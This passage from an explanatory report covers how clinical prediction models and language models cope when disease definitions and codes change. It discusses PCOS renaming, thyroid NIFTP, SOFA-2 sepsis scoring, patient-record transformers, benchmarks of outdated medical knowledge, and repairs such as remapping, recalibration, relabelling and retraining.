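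The name can still affect the data. A phenotype rule that searches clinical notes for "PCOS" or "polycystic" will miss patients as doctors adopt the new term. Endometriosis UK's *PCOS officially renamed to Polyendocrine Metabolic Ovarian Syndrome (PMOS)* (2026) describes a three-year transition, with full use planned for the 2028 guideline. Teede and colleagues report that work to align disease classifications with the new name is under way, so the codes or their titles may change too. Focus on Reproduction's *PCOS is renamed following unprecedented international consensus* (2026) reports that supporters hope the new name will increase awareness, diagnosis and screening. If they are right, recorded cases will rise because coding practice has changed, while the criteria stay fixed, and a model trained on earlier records will start to underestimate how many women receive the diagnosis.

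A developer should also check the 2028 guideline for changes to the criteria, not just the name, because such changes would naturally come in a new edition.

### Did the model become wrong, or did the yardstick move?

It is easy to argue that accuracy fell because the disease definition changed, not the model. The Afirma classifier measured the same genes in the same samples before and after the 2016 redefinition, and gave the same answers. Even results that doctors had filed years earlier lost accuracy when researchers relabelled the slides, although the redefinition could not have altered those calculations. On this reading, accuracy figures need a date to show which definition they were measured against.

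The opposing argument is that a result should be judged by what it means to the person reading it. A surgeon who saw "suspicious" in 2017 understood it as suspicious for cancer as cancer was defined in 2017. If the leaflet still said that 42 in 100 such patients have cancer, it was wrong, whatever definition the developer had used, and a patient could lose a whole thyroid because of it.

Both sides are right about different things, and most of their disagreement comes from not separating the model's calculation from the statement people attach to it. The calculation did not change, but the statement "This patient has a 42% chance of cancer" was true under the old criteria and is false under the new ones. Whoever publishes the statement is responsible for correcting it.

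The model may also have been wrong from the start in a way that the old label hid, a possibility that neither reading covers. The thyroid case fits this description. Pathologists renamed the tumour because patients with it did so well, so a test that counted detecting it as a success in 2012 was already sending people to surgery for something that rarely harmed them. Tal's point that labels only stand in for what users want to know applies here, since doctors wanted to find dangerous tumours. The evidence does not support the same verdict in the SOFA-2 case, because the patients who lose the label are about as likely to die as those who gain it, and each score contains information that the other lacks. The move to SOFA-2 is closer to a change in how the disease is measured, while the renaming of PCOS does not change the measurement.

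An auditor can separate these cases by looking at the outcomes of patients whose label changed. If those who lost the label did as well as people who never had it, the old definition was probably too broad, and a model trained on it has a fault that users should know about. If they did as badly as those who kept it, the problem may be in the new definition. If their outcomes fall in between, as in sepsis, the honest course is to report the model's accuracy under both definitions.

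### Which decisions turn on the answer

For some uses the redefinition makes no difference, and for others it decides the matter.

| Decision | What the user needs to know | Effect of the redefinition |
|---|---|---|
| Operate on an AUS nodule after a suspicious result? | Chance of cancer or NIFTP | None: 42 in 100 before and after |
| Remove half the thyroid or all of it? | Chance of cancer alone | Large: 24 in 100 instead of 42 |
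| Examine a patient after a sepsis alert? | Whether the patient is infected and getting worse | Small: patients with sepsis under either score alone died more often than those with sepsis under neither |
| Has the hospital's sepsis rate gone up? | Cases under one fixed version of the score | Large: about 7% more cases with no sicker patients |
| Does the record support a sepsis diagnosis on the bill? | Whether the patient meets the criteria the hospital has adopted | Decisive for the one patient in ten on whom the scores disagree |
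| Which of two sepsis models is better? | Accuracy of both on the same label | Large if the vendors used different versions |

Hospitals already face the billing question. In *Reviewing SOFA-2*, Prescott advises hospital documentation staff whose organisations use Sepsis-3 to review the new score and apply it to their existing practice. If a hospital follows this advice while its alert model still uses the original score, its documentation staff will question some diagnoses that the model would count as correct.

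Such a hospital should also take its thresholds from the published score, because summaries can differ from it. Prescott's summary table gives 3 points for the lungs when the oxygen ratio is below 225 and the patient has breathing support, but the score published by Ranzani and colleagues sets that threshold at 150. Suppose a patient with a suspected infection has a usual ratio of 290, which earns 1 point, and the ratio falls to 200 on high-flow oxygen. The patient would have sepsis under the summary, where the score rises by 2 to 3 points, but not under the published score, where it rises by only 1 to 2 points.

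## Testing language models and models trained on whole patient records

The thyroid classifier and the sepsis alerts each predicted one thing, so an auditor could write down the target and check whether any part of its definition was disputed. Two newer kinds of system answer thousands of questions, and nobody writes down the target for each. Models trained on patient records predict the next event in a person's history, and their vocabulary consists largely of medical codes. General language models learn from ordinary text, including guidelines that contradict each other because panels wrote them in different years.

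### How a code becomes a token

A token is one entry in the fixed list of units that a model takes in and produces. Chatbot tokens are words or parts of words, but in Delphi-2M a token is usually a disease. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, built Delphi-2M by adapting GPT-2, an early language model, to the records of 402,799 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. Each diagnosis becomes the first three characters of its ICD-10 code, paired with the age at which it first appeared. The 58-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes would have the token E11 at age 58. The list holds 1,256 diagnoses and death, plus a few entries for sex, body weight, smoking and alcohol. The team also added "no event" tokens to each history, about one every five years, so that long healthy stretches were not blank.

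Delphi-2M uses a patient's history to compute a rate λ for every disease on the list. The probability that disease j comes next is λj ÷ (the sum of all the rates). If its rate holds steady, the probability that it occurs within t years is 1 − e^(−λj × t). Suppose a patient's yearly rates are 0.02 for diabetes, 0.05 for high blood pressure and 0.03 for everything else combined. Diabetes then has a 20% chance of being the next event and about a 2% chance of appearing within a year. Among people of the same sex and similar age, Delphi-2M's AUROC averaged 0.76 across diseases and was 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead.

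Epic's Comet models keep more of each code. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained them on the records of 118 million patients. The researchers split each ICD-10-CM code into up to three tokens, containing characters one to three, four to five, and six to seven. E11.9 becomes "E11" and "9", and S35.411A, laceration of the right renal artery, becomes "S35", "41" and "1A". With this method, 2,429 diagnosis tokens can represent tens of thousands of codes.

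Comet estimates a patient's risk by simulating how their record might continue, one token at a time. It does this many times, and the estimated risk is the share of simulations that contain the event. If 9 of 60 simulations include heart failure within two years, the estimate is 15%. With 60 simulations, the estimate can only change in steps of 1.7 percentage points, but fewer than 1.5% of patients developed any one of the new diseases that Waxler and colleagues tested this way. They suspect that rare outcomes need more simulations.

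*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, a model of the same name trained on the records of patients of all ages with a vocabulary of 14,704 tokens. It predicted hospital readmission within 30 days with an AUROC of 0.799, compared with 0.772 for its predecessor, and its errors on four laboratory values were 18% to 46% smaller.

### Diseases outside the vocabulary

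A model trained on patient records can estimate risk only for the outcomes on its list. Delphi-2M has no token for COVID-19 because Shmatko and colleagues drew its disease list from ICD-10 chapters I to XVII, and WHO put the COVID-19 codes, which begin with U, in a later chapter. They tested the model on diagnoses from July 2021 to July 2022, during the pandemic, but the scores covered only the listed diseases and so did not reflect the omission. The model represents a patient with COVID-19 only through whatever else doctors recorded, such as pneumonia.

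The test on 1.93 million Danes has the same limit. The team converted Danish ICD-8 diagnoses to ICD-10 with published mappings and removed every code that the UK Biobank lacked. The AUROC averaged 0.67 in Denmark and 0.69 in the later British data. This is good evidence that the patterns carry over between countries, but only for diseases whose codes appear in both datasets.

New codes are also rare at first, and Curiosity gives a procedure a token only if Epic's base dataset contains at least 10,000 instances of it. Laboratory results recorded as text share a single "Other" token if they occur less often than that. A new operation therefore stays out of the model until surgeons have performed it thousands of times and Epic has retrained the model.

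Splitting codes into pieces only partly helps with new diagnoses. The diabetes remission code, E11.A, dates from October 2025, but Curiosity's training data end on 16 April 2025. If another code has already put the ending "A" on the list of pieces, the software can represent E11.A, but the training data contain no examples of that ending after E11 or of what follows it. The model will therefore almost never predict remission, and its forecasts for a patient who has the code will depend on what the ending meant in other codes. If the ending isn't on the list, the software has to drop it or enter an "unknown" token.

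### Diseases that panels have split, merged or redefined

Whether a model can represent a split between diagnoses depends on where their codes differ. Delphi-2M gives Asperger's syndrome (F84.5) and autistic disorder (F84.0) the same token, F84, so the 2013 merger doesn't affect it, but it could never tell the two apart. Comet gives them separate tokens, which preserves each clinic's habit of using one label or the other. Neither model can represent the 2021 change to the definition of glioblastoma, because the ICD-10-CM codes for brain cancer, C71.0 to C71.9, record the tumour's location but not its genes.

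Delphi-2M also keeps only the first occurrence of each diagnosis, so it cannot represent recovery, relapse or a diagnosis that doctors later withdrew, such as a thyroid cancer that pathologists would now call NIFTP.

If a panel changes the criteria for a diagnosis but keeps its code, the same token takes on a new meaning. A model could in principle learn that a code's meaning depends on the year. But Curiosity receives the starting year of a patient's record only as a five-year block, such as 2020–2024, which Nagarathnam and colleagues chose so that the model would handle future dates better. It can estimate the date of a later event by adding up the time tokens in between, but the estimate is too imprecise to place a change that took effect on a particular day.

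Models trained on patient records also learn patterns in how diagnoses are recorded. Doctors make 93% of septicaemia diagnoses in hospital, and Delphi-2M predicts a septicaemia rate eight times as high for people whose history contains any other hospital record. Some of that difference reflects real illness, but Shmatko and colleagues think part of it arises because the UK Biobank had different sources of records for different people.

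The published tests reveal little about the effect of code changes. Waxler and colleagues held back a random 10% of patients and left a split by date to future work. They defined the diseases to predict by ICD-10-CM codes, so the labels use the same coding system as the inputs. Their records begin in January 2012, when US clinicians still used ICD-9-CM. A buyer should ask how the diagnoses from before October 2015 got their ICD-10-CM tokens. Recorded death, an outcome new in Curiosity, depends least on codes. The model predicted it with an AUROC of 0.821 to 0.942 depending on the setting, though the records can miss people who die at home.

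A buyer can learn more from paired histories. The buyer takes a few hundred real records, copies each with one change that a code revision would make, such as E11.9 to E11.A or F84.5 to F84.0, and runs both versions with the same settings. If a predicted risk differs between the versions by more than it varies across repeated simulations, the label caused the difference. The vendor should also name the tokens that represent each target on the buyer's list. Any target without a token needs a different model.

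Shmatko and colleagues suggest that future models might draw meaning from free text instead of codes. Models that assign codes from written descriptions already do this in part. General language models do it entirely and have no fixed list of diseases, but the text they learn from mixes different definitions of the same disease.

### From MedChangeQA to ChronoEvo

The first tests of outdated medical knowledge in language models date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews, each of which pools the research on one medical question, into a question set called MedRevQA. Each question has three possible answers: supported, refuted, or not enough information. The 512 cases in which an updated review had reached a different verdict became a second set, MedChangeQA. For example, a 2011 review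 found too little evidence that long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children, and the 2019 update found that they may help a little. Eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, gave the outdated verdict for 32% to 41% of the changed questions.

That figure is less alarming than it looks, because someone guessing at random among three answers would choose the outdated one a third of the time. It mostly shows that the models did badly on questions where the evidence had changed. The team also read the answers and found that they tended to cite particular studies, including many Cochrane reviews about a decade old, which better supports the idea that the models were recalling outdated evidence. When the team searched the public training text of one model, OLMo 2, they found that older reviews appeared in it more often than recent ones.

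In *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes and a false "outdated" version of each, which they wrote by hand. They presented both versions within 4,290 invented patient stories. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the false ones. A model that agreed with everything would endorse all the current recommendations and reject none of the false ones, so a test that asks only about current advice gives high scores to models that tend to agree.

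*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real guideline revisions. Each of its 721 multiple-choice questions offers the current recommendation, the superseded one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current answer 71% of the time, the superseded one 15% and either of the wrong ones 3%. The wrong answers provide a baseline that MedChangeQA lacks. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5's errors leaned heavily towards old guidance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, chose the superseded answer 23% of the time and a wrong one 19%, which looks more like a general lack of knowledge. Accuracy fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended.

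When the team named the year of the old guideline and asked for its advice, accuracy dropped to between a quarter and just over half of its former level. For cases with exactly two versions, the researchers then stated each year from 2000 to 2026 in turn and asked whether the model agreed with the old statement and with the new one. A correct set of answers switches once, in the year of the revision. GPT-5 managed this in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no recognisable pattern. The measure is strict, with 54 answers per case, and the percentages appear to rest on only 55 cases. Even so, these models did very badly at using a stated date to select the right definition, which is a problem for any hospital that relies on this method.

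Search tools did not always help. In a separate run, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current guidance without tools, 85.3% with one set of tools and 76.6% with another. In one failure, the software had found the right guideline but also documents that conflicted with it.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested whether models could update medical advice when they didn't have to search for the evidence. Their dataset, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions from successive editions of guidelines. They gave each of 14 models the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new edition, and asked it to write the updated advice. GPT-5 then graded each answer on whether it reflected the change, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated the revision.

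| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The middle column matters most for a clinic. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, still gave clinically wrong advice in about one of every twelve answers when given the new evidence. The right-hand column uses a stricter standard, since an answer can be safe and still omit a detail. Two clinicians who graded 300 Qwen3-4B answers found 144 incomplete and judged 61 of those clinically wrong, so the omissions often matter. The clinicians were stricter than GPT-5, accepting 52.0% of these answers as complete, while GPT-5 accepted 57.3%.

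Results varied with the kind of revision. When a new recommendation replaced an old one, Qwen3-4B reflected the change in 94.5% of cases and incorporated it fully in 41.1%. Outdated content remained in 10.7% of answers about changes in the strength or certainty of advice, compared with 3.0% of answers about additions to a guideline. An instruction to prioritize the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% of all answers but left the rate of full incorporation about the same.

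Most of this evidence concerns treatment advice. Only 293 of the 1,709 revisions (17%) were changes to diagnosis or to a threshold, and some of those thresholds govern treatment. Finding out how a model handles a redefined disease requires testing that directly.

### A test for one changed definition

The test starts with a patient whose diagnosis depends on the definition used, such as an adult in the United States whose blood pressure averages 134/84 over several visits. This patient has hypertension under the 2017 American guideline but would not have had it under the previous one. The tester asks the model "Does this patient have hypertension?" in five forms.

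| What the prompt adds | Right answer | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes under the current American definition, with the cut-off stated | A bare yes or no, or a "no" that treats 140/90 as the only definition |
| The old definition, by name | No | "Yes": the newer cut-off overrides the instruction |
| The new definition, by name | Yes | "No", or the right answer with the wrong cut-off |
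| A date, for each year from 2012 to 2016 and 2018 to 2024 | No up to 2016, yes from 2018 | The same answer in every year, a switch in the wrong year, or answers that flicker |
| The text of the current guideline | Yes, for the reason in the text | "No", or a "yes" followed by advice from the old guideline |

The prompts on which a model fails help show why it fails. If it fails only when the prompt doesn't name a definition, it can apply the new one but does not do so by default, and naming it may be enough. If it also fails when the prompt names the new definition but succeeds when the prompt includes the definition's text, the prompt must include the text every time. If it fails even with the text, it should not be used to apply this definition. If its answers switch back and forth between definitions as the stated date changes, staff cannot use it to interpret old records by stating the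 year.

Some evaluators already tell the model which definition to use. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), the shared prompt instructs each model to stage tumours by the ninth edition of the international staging system and to use version 4.2025 of a named treatment guideline. This is good practice for measuring clinical skill, but it cannot show which edition the model would have used without that instruction.

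Every test set needs controls. A patient at 118/74 doesn't have hypertension under either definition, and one at 152/96 has it under both. A model that says the first patient has hypertension is probably just agreeing with the question. Pairs whose labels change in opposite directions are even better, such as the two invented sepsis patients, one of whom gains the label under SOFA-2 while the other loses it. The definitions should disagree on all the remaining cases, because a model can get the others right without having learned the new definition. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) describes GPT-4o following guidelines that came out after its release, partly because new editions repeat old recommendations.

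In the last form of the prompt, testers should also include the old guidance, as Zeng and colleagues did, because real charts contain old notes. They should also read the reasons the model gives for its answers. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three failures in cancer care: a wrong stage, an outdated treatment, and an overconfident rationale. The overconfident rationale is the hardest to catch because it supports old advice with evidence that was sound when the advice was current.

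### Diagnosis as an interface

All of these tests assume that the model should produce the right label. Huang and Lu (2026) question that assumption in *Should Clinical Foundation Models Reason Through Disease Labels?* They argue that a disease label is a compressed summary whose level of detail reflects both biology and what clinicians and institutions could reliably name, teach, remember and share. A model trained on records represents each patient internally as a long list of numbers, which nobody has to remember or teach. Huang and Lu would let the model reason over that representation, train it towards a clinical decision, and have it produce a diagnosis only when a clinician, payer, regulator or registry needs one. The diagnosis would then translate the patient's state into a form that people and institutions can use.

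Reporting only the most likely diagnosis can discard information about a patient's risk. Suppose a model gives a patient a 60% chance of a mild condition with a 2% risk of death and a 40% chance of a serious one with a 30% risk. The mild diagnosis is correct more often than not, but it suggests a risk of 2%, while the weighted risk is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 30% = 13.2%. *Accuracy Is Not Risk* (2026) makes this argument with other hypothetical cases. It also warns that when the risk within a diagnosis varies from patient to patient, the weighted figure can be worse than a well-chosen label.

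Huang and Lu propose an experiment to settle the matter. Researchers would build one model on disease labels and another on the internal representations of a record model, using the same data and computing power. They would then compare the two on response to treatment, the course of the disease, dose, timing and side effects, all defined outside the coding system. The proposed test case is chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer in patients who carry a fused gene called BCR-ABL. This is a hard test of their view because few disease labels are as precise. A laboratory can detect the gene, and the main drugs, tyrosine kinase inhibitors, block the protein it makes.

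There is some reason to expect differences among patients who share the label. *Deep cytomorphology identifies erythroid skewing and monocytic morphology to predict TKI sensitivity* reports a model that combined images of bone marrow cells with clinical data to predict how well patients with this leukaemia would respond to the drugs. Its AUROC was 0.76, against 0.53 for a standard clinical score and 0.61 for the speed at which the BCR-ABL signal fell. But the model used marrow images, which a record model does not have, and it was compared with clinical measures, so the result doesn't show whether a representation learned from health records would outperform the label.

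The proposal also leaves much of the category problem in place. Delphi-2M and Curiosity build their representations from codes, so these reflect whatever the codes merged or left out, along with patterns such as Delphi-2M's link between septicaemia and hospital records. Outcomes outside the coding system also depend on definitions. Doctors judge response in this leukaemia partly by whether the BCR-ABL level falls below 0.1% on an international scale, a threshold chosen by a panel. And whenever a payer asks for a code, somebody has to decide which version of the criteria the translation follows. The proposal would make less depend on that decision, because a revision would change the translation while the part of the model that chooses a treatment could stay the same.

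Huang and Lu state the limit themselves. Where a label is already a sufficient statistic for the decision, a richer representation adds nothing. In symbols, if

P(outcome | label, everything else in the record) = P(outcome | label)

for each treatment on offer, then the label contains all the information that the decision can use. The condition belongs to a decision as much as to a disease. For the question of whether a leukaemia patient should receive a tyrosine kinase inhibitor at all, BCR-ABL comes close to meeting it. For the choice among those drugs it may not: in the marrow study, poor-risk patients on the newer drugs did about as well as favourable-risk patients on imatinib, the original one.

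## Repairing a model after its categories change

When disease codes or definitions change, a hospital that runs a model built on them has to keep it working. The right repair depends on whether the change affected the model's inputs, its target or both. In order of increasing effort, a team can remap the inputs, group codes into clinical concepts, drop the codes, recalibrate the predicted risks, relabel old patients or retrain the model.

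### Remapping the inputs

Remapping translates the codes in each new record into the codes the model was trained on. It repairs a model after a code change and requires a translation table, such as the official mappings, but no patient outcomes. For example, if a model has an input for ICD-9-CM category 250, a short program can set that input to 1 whenever a new record contains an E10 or E11 code.

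Translating inputs is easier than translating outputs. New records usually contain the more detailed code, so the translation is mostly from specific to general and loses detail that the old model never used. Software that assigns codes to clinical notes has to translate in the other direction, from one old code to one of several new ones.

*Laya-IsoToken* (Wang, 2026) shows how badly translating a model's old codes into new ones can work. Wang trained coding software on ICD-9 discharge summaries from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV, had it predict ICD-9 codes for new patients, and translated the predictions into ICD-10. With the official mappings in both directions, the F1 score was 20.1 out of 100, because a single old code could lead to as many as 453 new ones and the software assigned far too many. With only the ICD-9-to-ICD-10 mapping, the score was 25.7. A rule that let each phrase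 in a note support only one of several similar codes raised the two-way score to 28.7. Software trained on about 89,000 ICD-10 notes scores 58.5, though on an easier test that covers only the common codes.

Some pairs of code sets have no official table for converting between them. *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (2026) builds one by having a language model write a fuller description of each code, then comparing the descriptions. The team tested this on digestive, infectious and respiratory diseases by scoring the results against existing tables. For ICD-11 and Australia's version of ICD-10, they had to chain two tables through WHO's ICD-10. This kind of test marks a mapping as correct when it repeats a mistake in the tables, so clinicians still need to check the mappings for the codes that matter most to the model.

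Remapping does nothing for a redefinition. A diagnosis that keeps its code translates to itself, while the patients behind it change.

### Grouping codes into clinical concepts

A team that expects more changes can replace individual codes with concepts such as "diabetes" or "heart rate" and train the model on those. After the next change, the team updates the list of codes behind each concept without changing the model.

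The best evidence comes from a change of record software. In 2008 the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess moved its intensive care units from the CareVue record system to MetaVision, and every measurement got a new identifier. Heart rate went from item 211 to item 220045. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Bret Nestor and colleagues used the first 24 hours of 21,877 intensive care stays to predict whether the patient would die there and whether the stay would exceed three days.

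One version of each model used 181 raw identifiers for laboratory results and vital signs. For another, the team used expert knowledge to group the identifiers into 68 concepts, for example by merging the two for heart rate and combining three kinds of glucose test. The team then simulated a hospital that retrains its models every year on all its past data, and tested each model on the following year. The table gives the results for predicting death, from 2003 onwards. The drop is the largest fall from the first test year to any later one.

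| Model | Average AUROC, raw identifiers | Average AUROC, grouped concepts | Largest drop, raw | Largest drop, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D, a recurrent network that handles missing values | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The models trained on raw identifiers performed much worse after the switch, even though the team retrained them every year, because the columns they had learned from were now empty and the new columns had almost no history. Only the GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of new data. For length of stay, the random forest's largest drop was 0.10 with raw identifiers and 0.03 with concepts.

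Simpler grouping methods did not work as well. Principal component analysis, which compresses many columns into a few, did worse than the raw identifiers. Software that grouped items by matching their names to a medical dictionary helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D to some extent, but the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. Splitting the data randomly would have hidden much of the problem, since the random forest on raw identifiers had an AUROC of 0.82 when the years were shuffled.

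This evidence has two limits. The groupings fit one hospital's database, so another hospital has to make its own. Also, two identifiers for heart rate mean the same thing, but an old and a new diagnosis code often cover slightly different patients. Grouping fails when a concept gains or loses patients at the switch, as the federal heart attack category did when it began to include non-STEMI cases. A team can see this change in the monthly plot of each input, so it should draw one for every concept as well as every code.

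### Dropping the codes

If nobody can translate the codes reliably, a team can retrain the model on its old data without them, which requires no new records. Blanking the codes in the existing model is not a substitute, because it would produce the same fault the switch caused, a column of zeros.

How much accuracy a model loses without diagnosis codes depends on its other inputs. When Yang and colleagues removed the codes in the Boston sepsis experiment, the recurrent network lost almost nothing on a random split, but the logistic regression lost 0.055 of AUROC. *An administrative data merging solution for dealing with missing data* reports that, in a registry of heart patients, models predicting death had an AUROC of 0.745 from the registry's own clinical variables and 0.780 after the team filled the gaps with hospital diagnosis codes. Dropping codes is therefore a reasonable stopgap for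 a model with plenty of vital signs and laboratory results but a poor one for a model that relies mainly on diagnoses, and it does not help when the codes are also the label.

### Recalibrating to a new disease rate

Sometimes a model still ranks patients well but its risks are too low or too high. If the disease has become more common, and nothing else has changed, a formula corrects every score:

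new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability. Suppose prevalence rises from 10% to 15%, and the model gives a patient a risk of 20%.

1. The old prevalence odds are 0.10 ÷ 0.90 = 0.111.
2. The new prevalence odds are 0.15 ÷ 0.85 = 0.176.
3. The ratio is 0.176 ÷ 0.111 = 1.59.
4. The patient's old odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25, and the new odds are 0.25 × 1.59 = 0.397.
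5. The new risk is 0.397 ÷ 1.397 = 28%.

A score of 5% becomes 7.7% in the same way, and a score of 60% becomes 70%.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A patient's odds of disease are the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often patients with the disease have this set of findings than patients without it. If each set of findings is as common as before within both groups, the likelihood ratio stays the same and only the prevalence odds change.

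In a logistic regression, the correction adds the natural logarithm of the ratio, here 0.46, to the intercept, the constant that the model adds to every patient's log-odds. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. *Risk prediction models for incident type 2 diabetes in Chinese people* makes the same adjustment and therefore does not recompute the AUROC afterwards.

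The team needs to estimate the new prevalence from recent patients whose outcomes are known. If the rate is near 15%, about 1,200 patients are enough to estimate it to within two percentage points. If the model predicts an outcome five years ahead, recent patients' outcomes are not known yet.

A single shift works poorly if the error differs between low and high risks. The suicide-risk models overstated the highest risks but got most others nearly right, so lowering every score would have made the accurate ones worse. A common next step is to fit two numbers on recent patients, an intercept and a slope that stretches or shrinks the log-odds. *Effect of model updating strategies* tested both methods on published diabetes models in a South African population. Both improved calibration, but neither much improved how the models ranked patients by risk. Re-estimating some of the models' weights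 improved the ranking in validation for only one model, from an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62, and the intervals overlapped widely.

### Why the formula fails when the boundary moves

The prevalence correction depends on sick patients looking the same as before. When a panel lowers a threshold, the new cases are milder than the old ones, so that condition no longer holds.

The 2017 American guideline on blood pressure raised the share of US adults with hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%. The prevalence odds rose by a factor of 1.79, and the formula turns a 20% risk into 31%. Now take two people to whom a model gave a 20% risk under the old definition. One has a 5% chance of an average pressure in the band that the guideline added, and the other has a 50% chance. For a change that only adds cases, the correct sum is:

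new risk = old risk + chance of being in the added band

The formula gives both people a risk of 31%, but the first person's risk is 25% and the second's is 70%. If the team instead recalibrates on patients with the new label, it can correct the average risk for everyone who scored 20%. But no adjustment of the score can separate these two people, because their scores are the same. To separate them, the team has to fit new weights using new labels.

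The formula fails in a different way when coding practice changes. Suppose coders used to record half of all true cases and now record three-quarters, regardless of the patient. The recorded rate rises from 10% to 15%, as in the first example, but each patient's chance of a recorded diagnosis is now 1.5 times as high. A score of 40% should become 60%, but the formula gives 51%. The right correction for the same rise in prevalence therefore depends on its cause.

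The change also often affects some patients more than others. In the insurance claims that Ji and colleagues studied, the overall rate of inpatient consultations fell from 0.52% to 0.35% in 2019. The formula would lower a heart failure patient's risk from 7.5% to about 5.2%, but the observed rate was 1.8%. They worked out the conditions under which a separate ratio for each group of patients would be enough, and concluded that health data are unlikely to meet them.

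When a disease is redefined, a model's ranking of patients can hold up better than its risk estimates. *Performance of early risk assessment tools* tested fifteen published models that predict diabetes in pregnancy, a condition whose diagnostic criteria have changed over time. The best had an AUROC of 0.77, but most were poorly calibrated, and the study lists diagnostic criteria among the factors that affect calibration. A clinic might keep such a model if it only wants to offer early testing to the highest-scoring women, but it should check the model's risk estimates against diagnoses made under the current criteria before telling a woman that her risk is 12%.

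### Relabelling old patients

Relabelling means deciding from old records whether each patient has the disease under the new definition. It corrects what the model is trained to predict, which none of the less laborious methods can do. A program can often do the relabelling if the records hold the right measurements, as with SOFA-2 or the six kidney outcomes that became one. Otherwise experts have to review the records again.

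How many patients reviewers must recheck depends on whether the new definition removes cases, adds them, or does both. If it only removes cases, as with NIFTP, reviewers can skip everyone previously labelled negative. If it only adds cases, they can skip everyone previously labelled positive. The 2021 classification of brain tumours did both, so every patient needed to be reviewed again.

Many researchers have had to recheck diagnoses in the Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of tumour data, because it still lists the old ones. For *DNA damage response profile distinguishes poor-acting gliomas with shared methylome signatures*, two neuropathologists reassessed 792 brain tumours. They changed the diagnosis of 30 tumours in the glioblastoma collection (11.4%) and 282 in the lower-grade collection (53.3%), including 72 that became glioblastomas. A model trained with only the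 collection names as labels would have learned those 72 as lower-grade tumours.

*Reclassification of TCGA Diffuse Glioma Profiles* used an algorithm instead of pathologists and updated 828 of 1,122 cases. That larger share may include tumours that only received a new name, so the two counts are not directly comparable. The new labels matched the tumours' molecular data better and separated patients more clearly by survival, although survival in two of the new groups was indistinguishable. Older diagnostic classifiers performed differently against the new labels, which is a reason to retest a model as soon as relabelling is done.

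AI teams now routinely reclassify tumours before analysing them. For *Prognostic stratification of glioblastoma patients by unsupervised clustering of morphology patterns*, the team's neuropathologist reclassified both TCGA collections before a computer grouped the microscope images of glioblastoma. The study then included some tumours from the lower-grade collection and excluded a few from the glioblastoma collection.

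Missing tests are the usual obstacle. *Integrative bioinformatic and experimental analysis reveals prognostic and immunological roles* used tumour samples from a platform that had not yet adopted the 2021 rules, filled in genetic results from two other sources, and excluded samples that still lacked a key marker from its subgroup analyses. A team that does the same should report how many patients it excluded and check for bias by comparing the excluded patients' age, survival and hospital with those of the rest.

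The new labelling rule also has to go on the specification sheet, because several groups have relabelled the same brain tumours, so two models "trained on TCGA under the 2021 criteria" may have learned from different labels.

### Retraining on old and new codes together

Retraining is the most demanding repair because it needs enough patients with the new codes or labels. After a switch, those patients are scarce, while most of the available records still use the old codes. In their May 2026 study, Liu and Nguyen trained one automated coder on records in both code sets.

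Their data came from three sets of notes from the Boston hospital, one with ICD-10 codes (122,278 notes) and two with ICD-9 codes (209,326 and 52,712 notes). Their model turns the written description of each code into a list of numbers and uses that list to search the note for relevant words. Each training batch contains notes from only one ICD version, and the program shuffles the batches together.

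The largest gain came on rare codes, which appear fewer than ten times in the data but make up about 70% of the 26,085 ICD-10 codes. F1 on these rose from 8.4 to 10.7, and F1 on rare ICD-9 codes rose from 7.2 to 10.9. On the roughly 8,000 common ICD-10 codes, overall F1 barely changed, from 57.5 to 58.0, while macro F1, which counts every code equally, rose from 27.9 to 29.9. PLM-ICD, an established coding model trained only on ICD-10 notes, had a slightly higher overall F1 of 58.5 but a macro F1 of only 21.1.

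The combined model also replaced three separate PLM-ICD models, one for each set of notes. It took 57 hours to train and had 37 million weights, while the separate models took 95 hours and had 402 million.

Liu and Nguyen suggest that a model trained on old records could give a hospital a head start after a major revision. Their experiment doesn't test that directly, because they trained the model on tens of thousands of ICD-10 notes as well. All the notes came from one hospital, and some patients may appear in both ICD-9 sets, which could inflate the ICD-9 results.

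### Reading the description instead of the code

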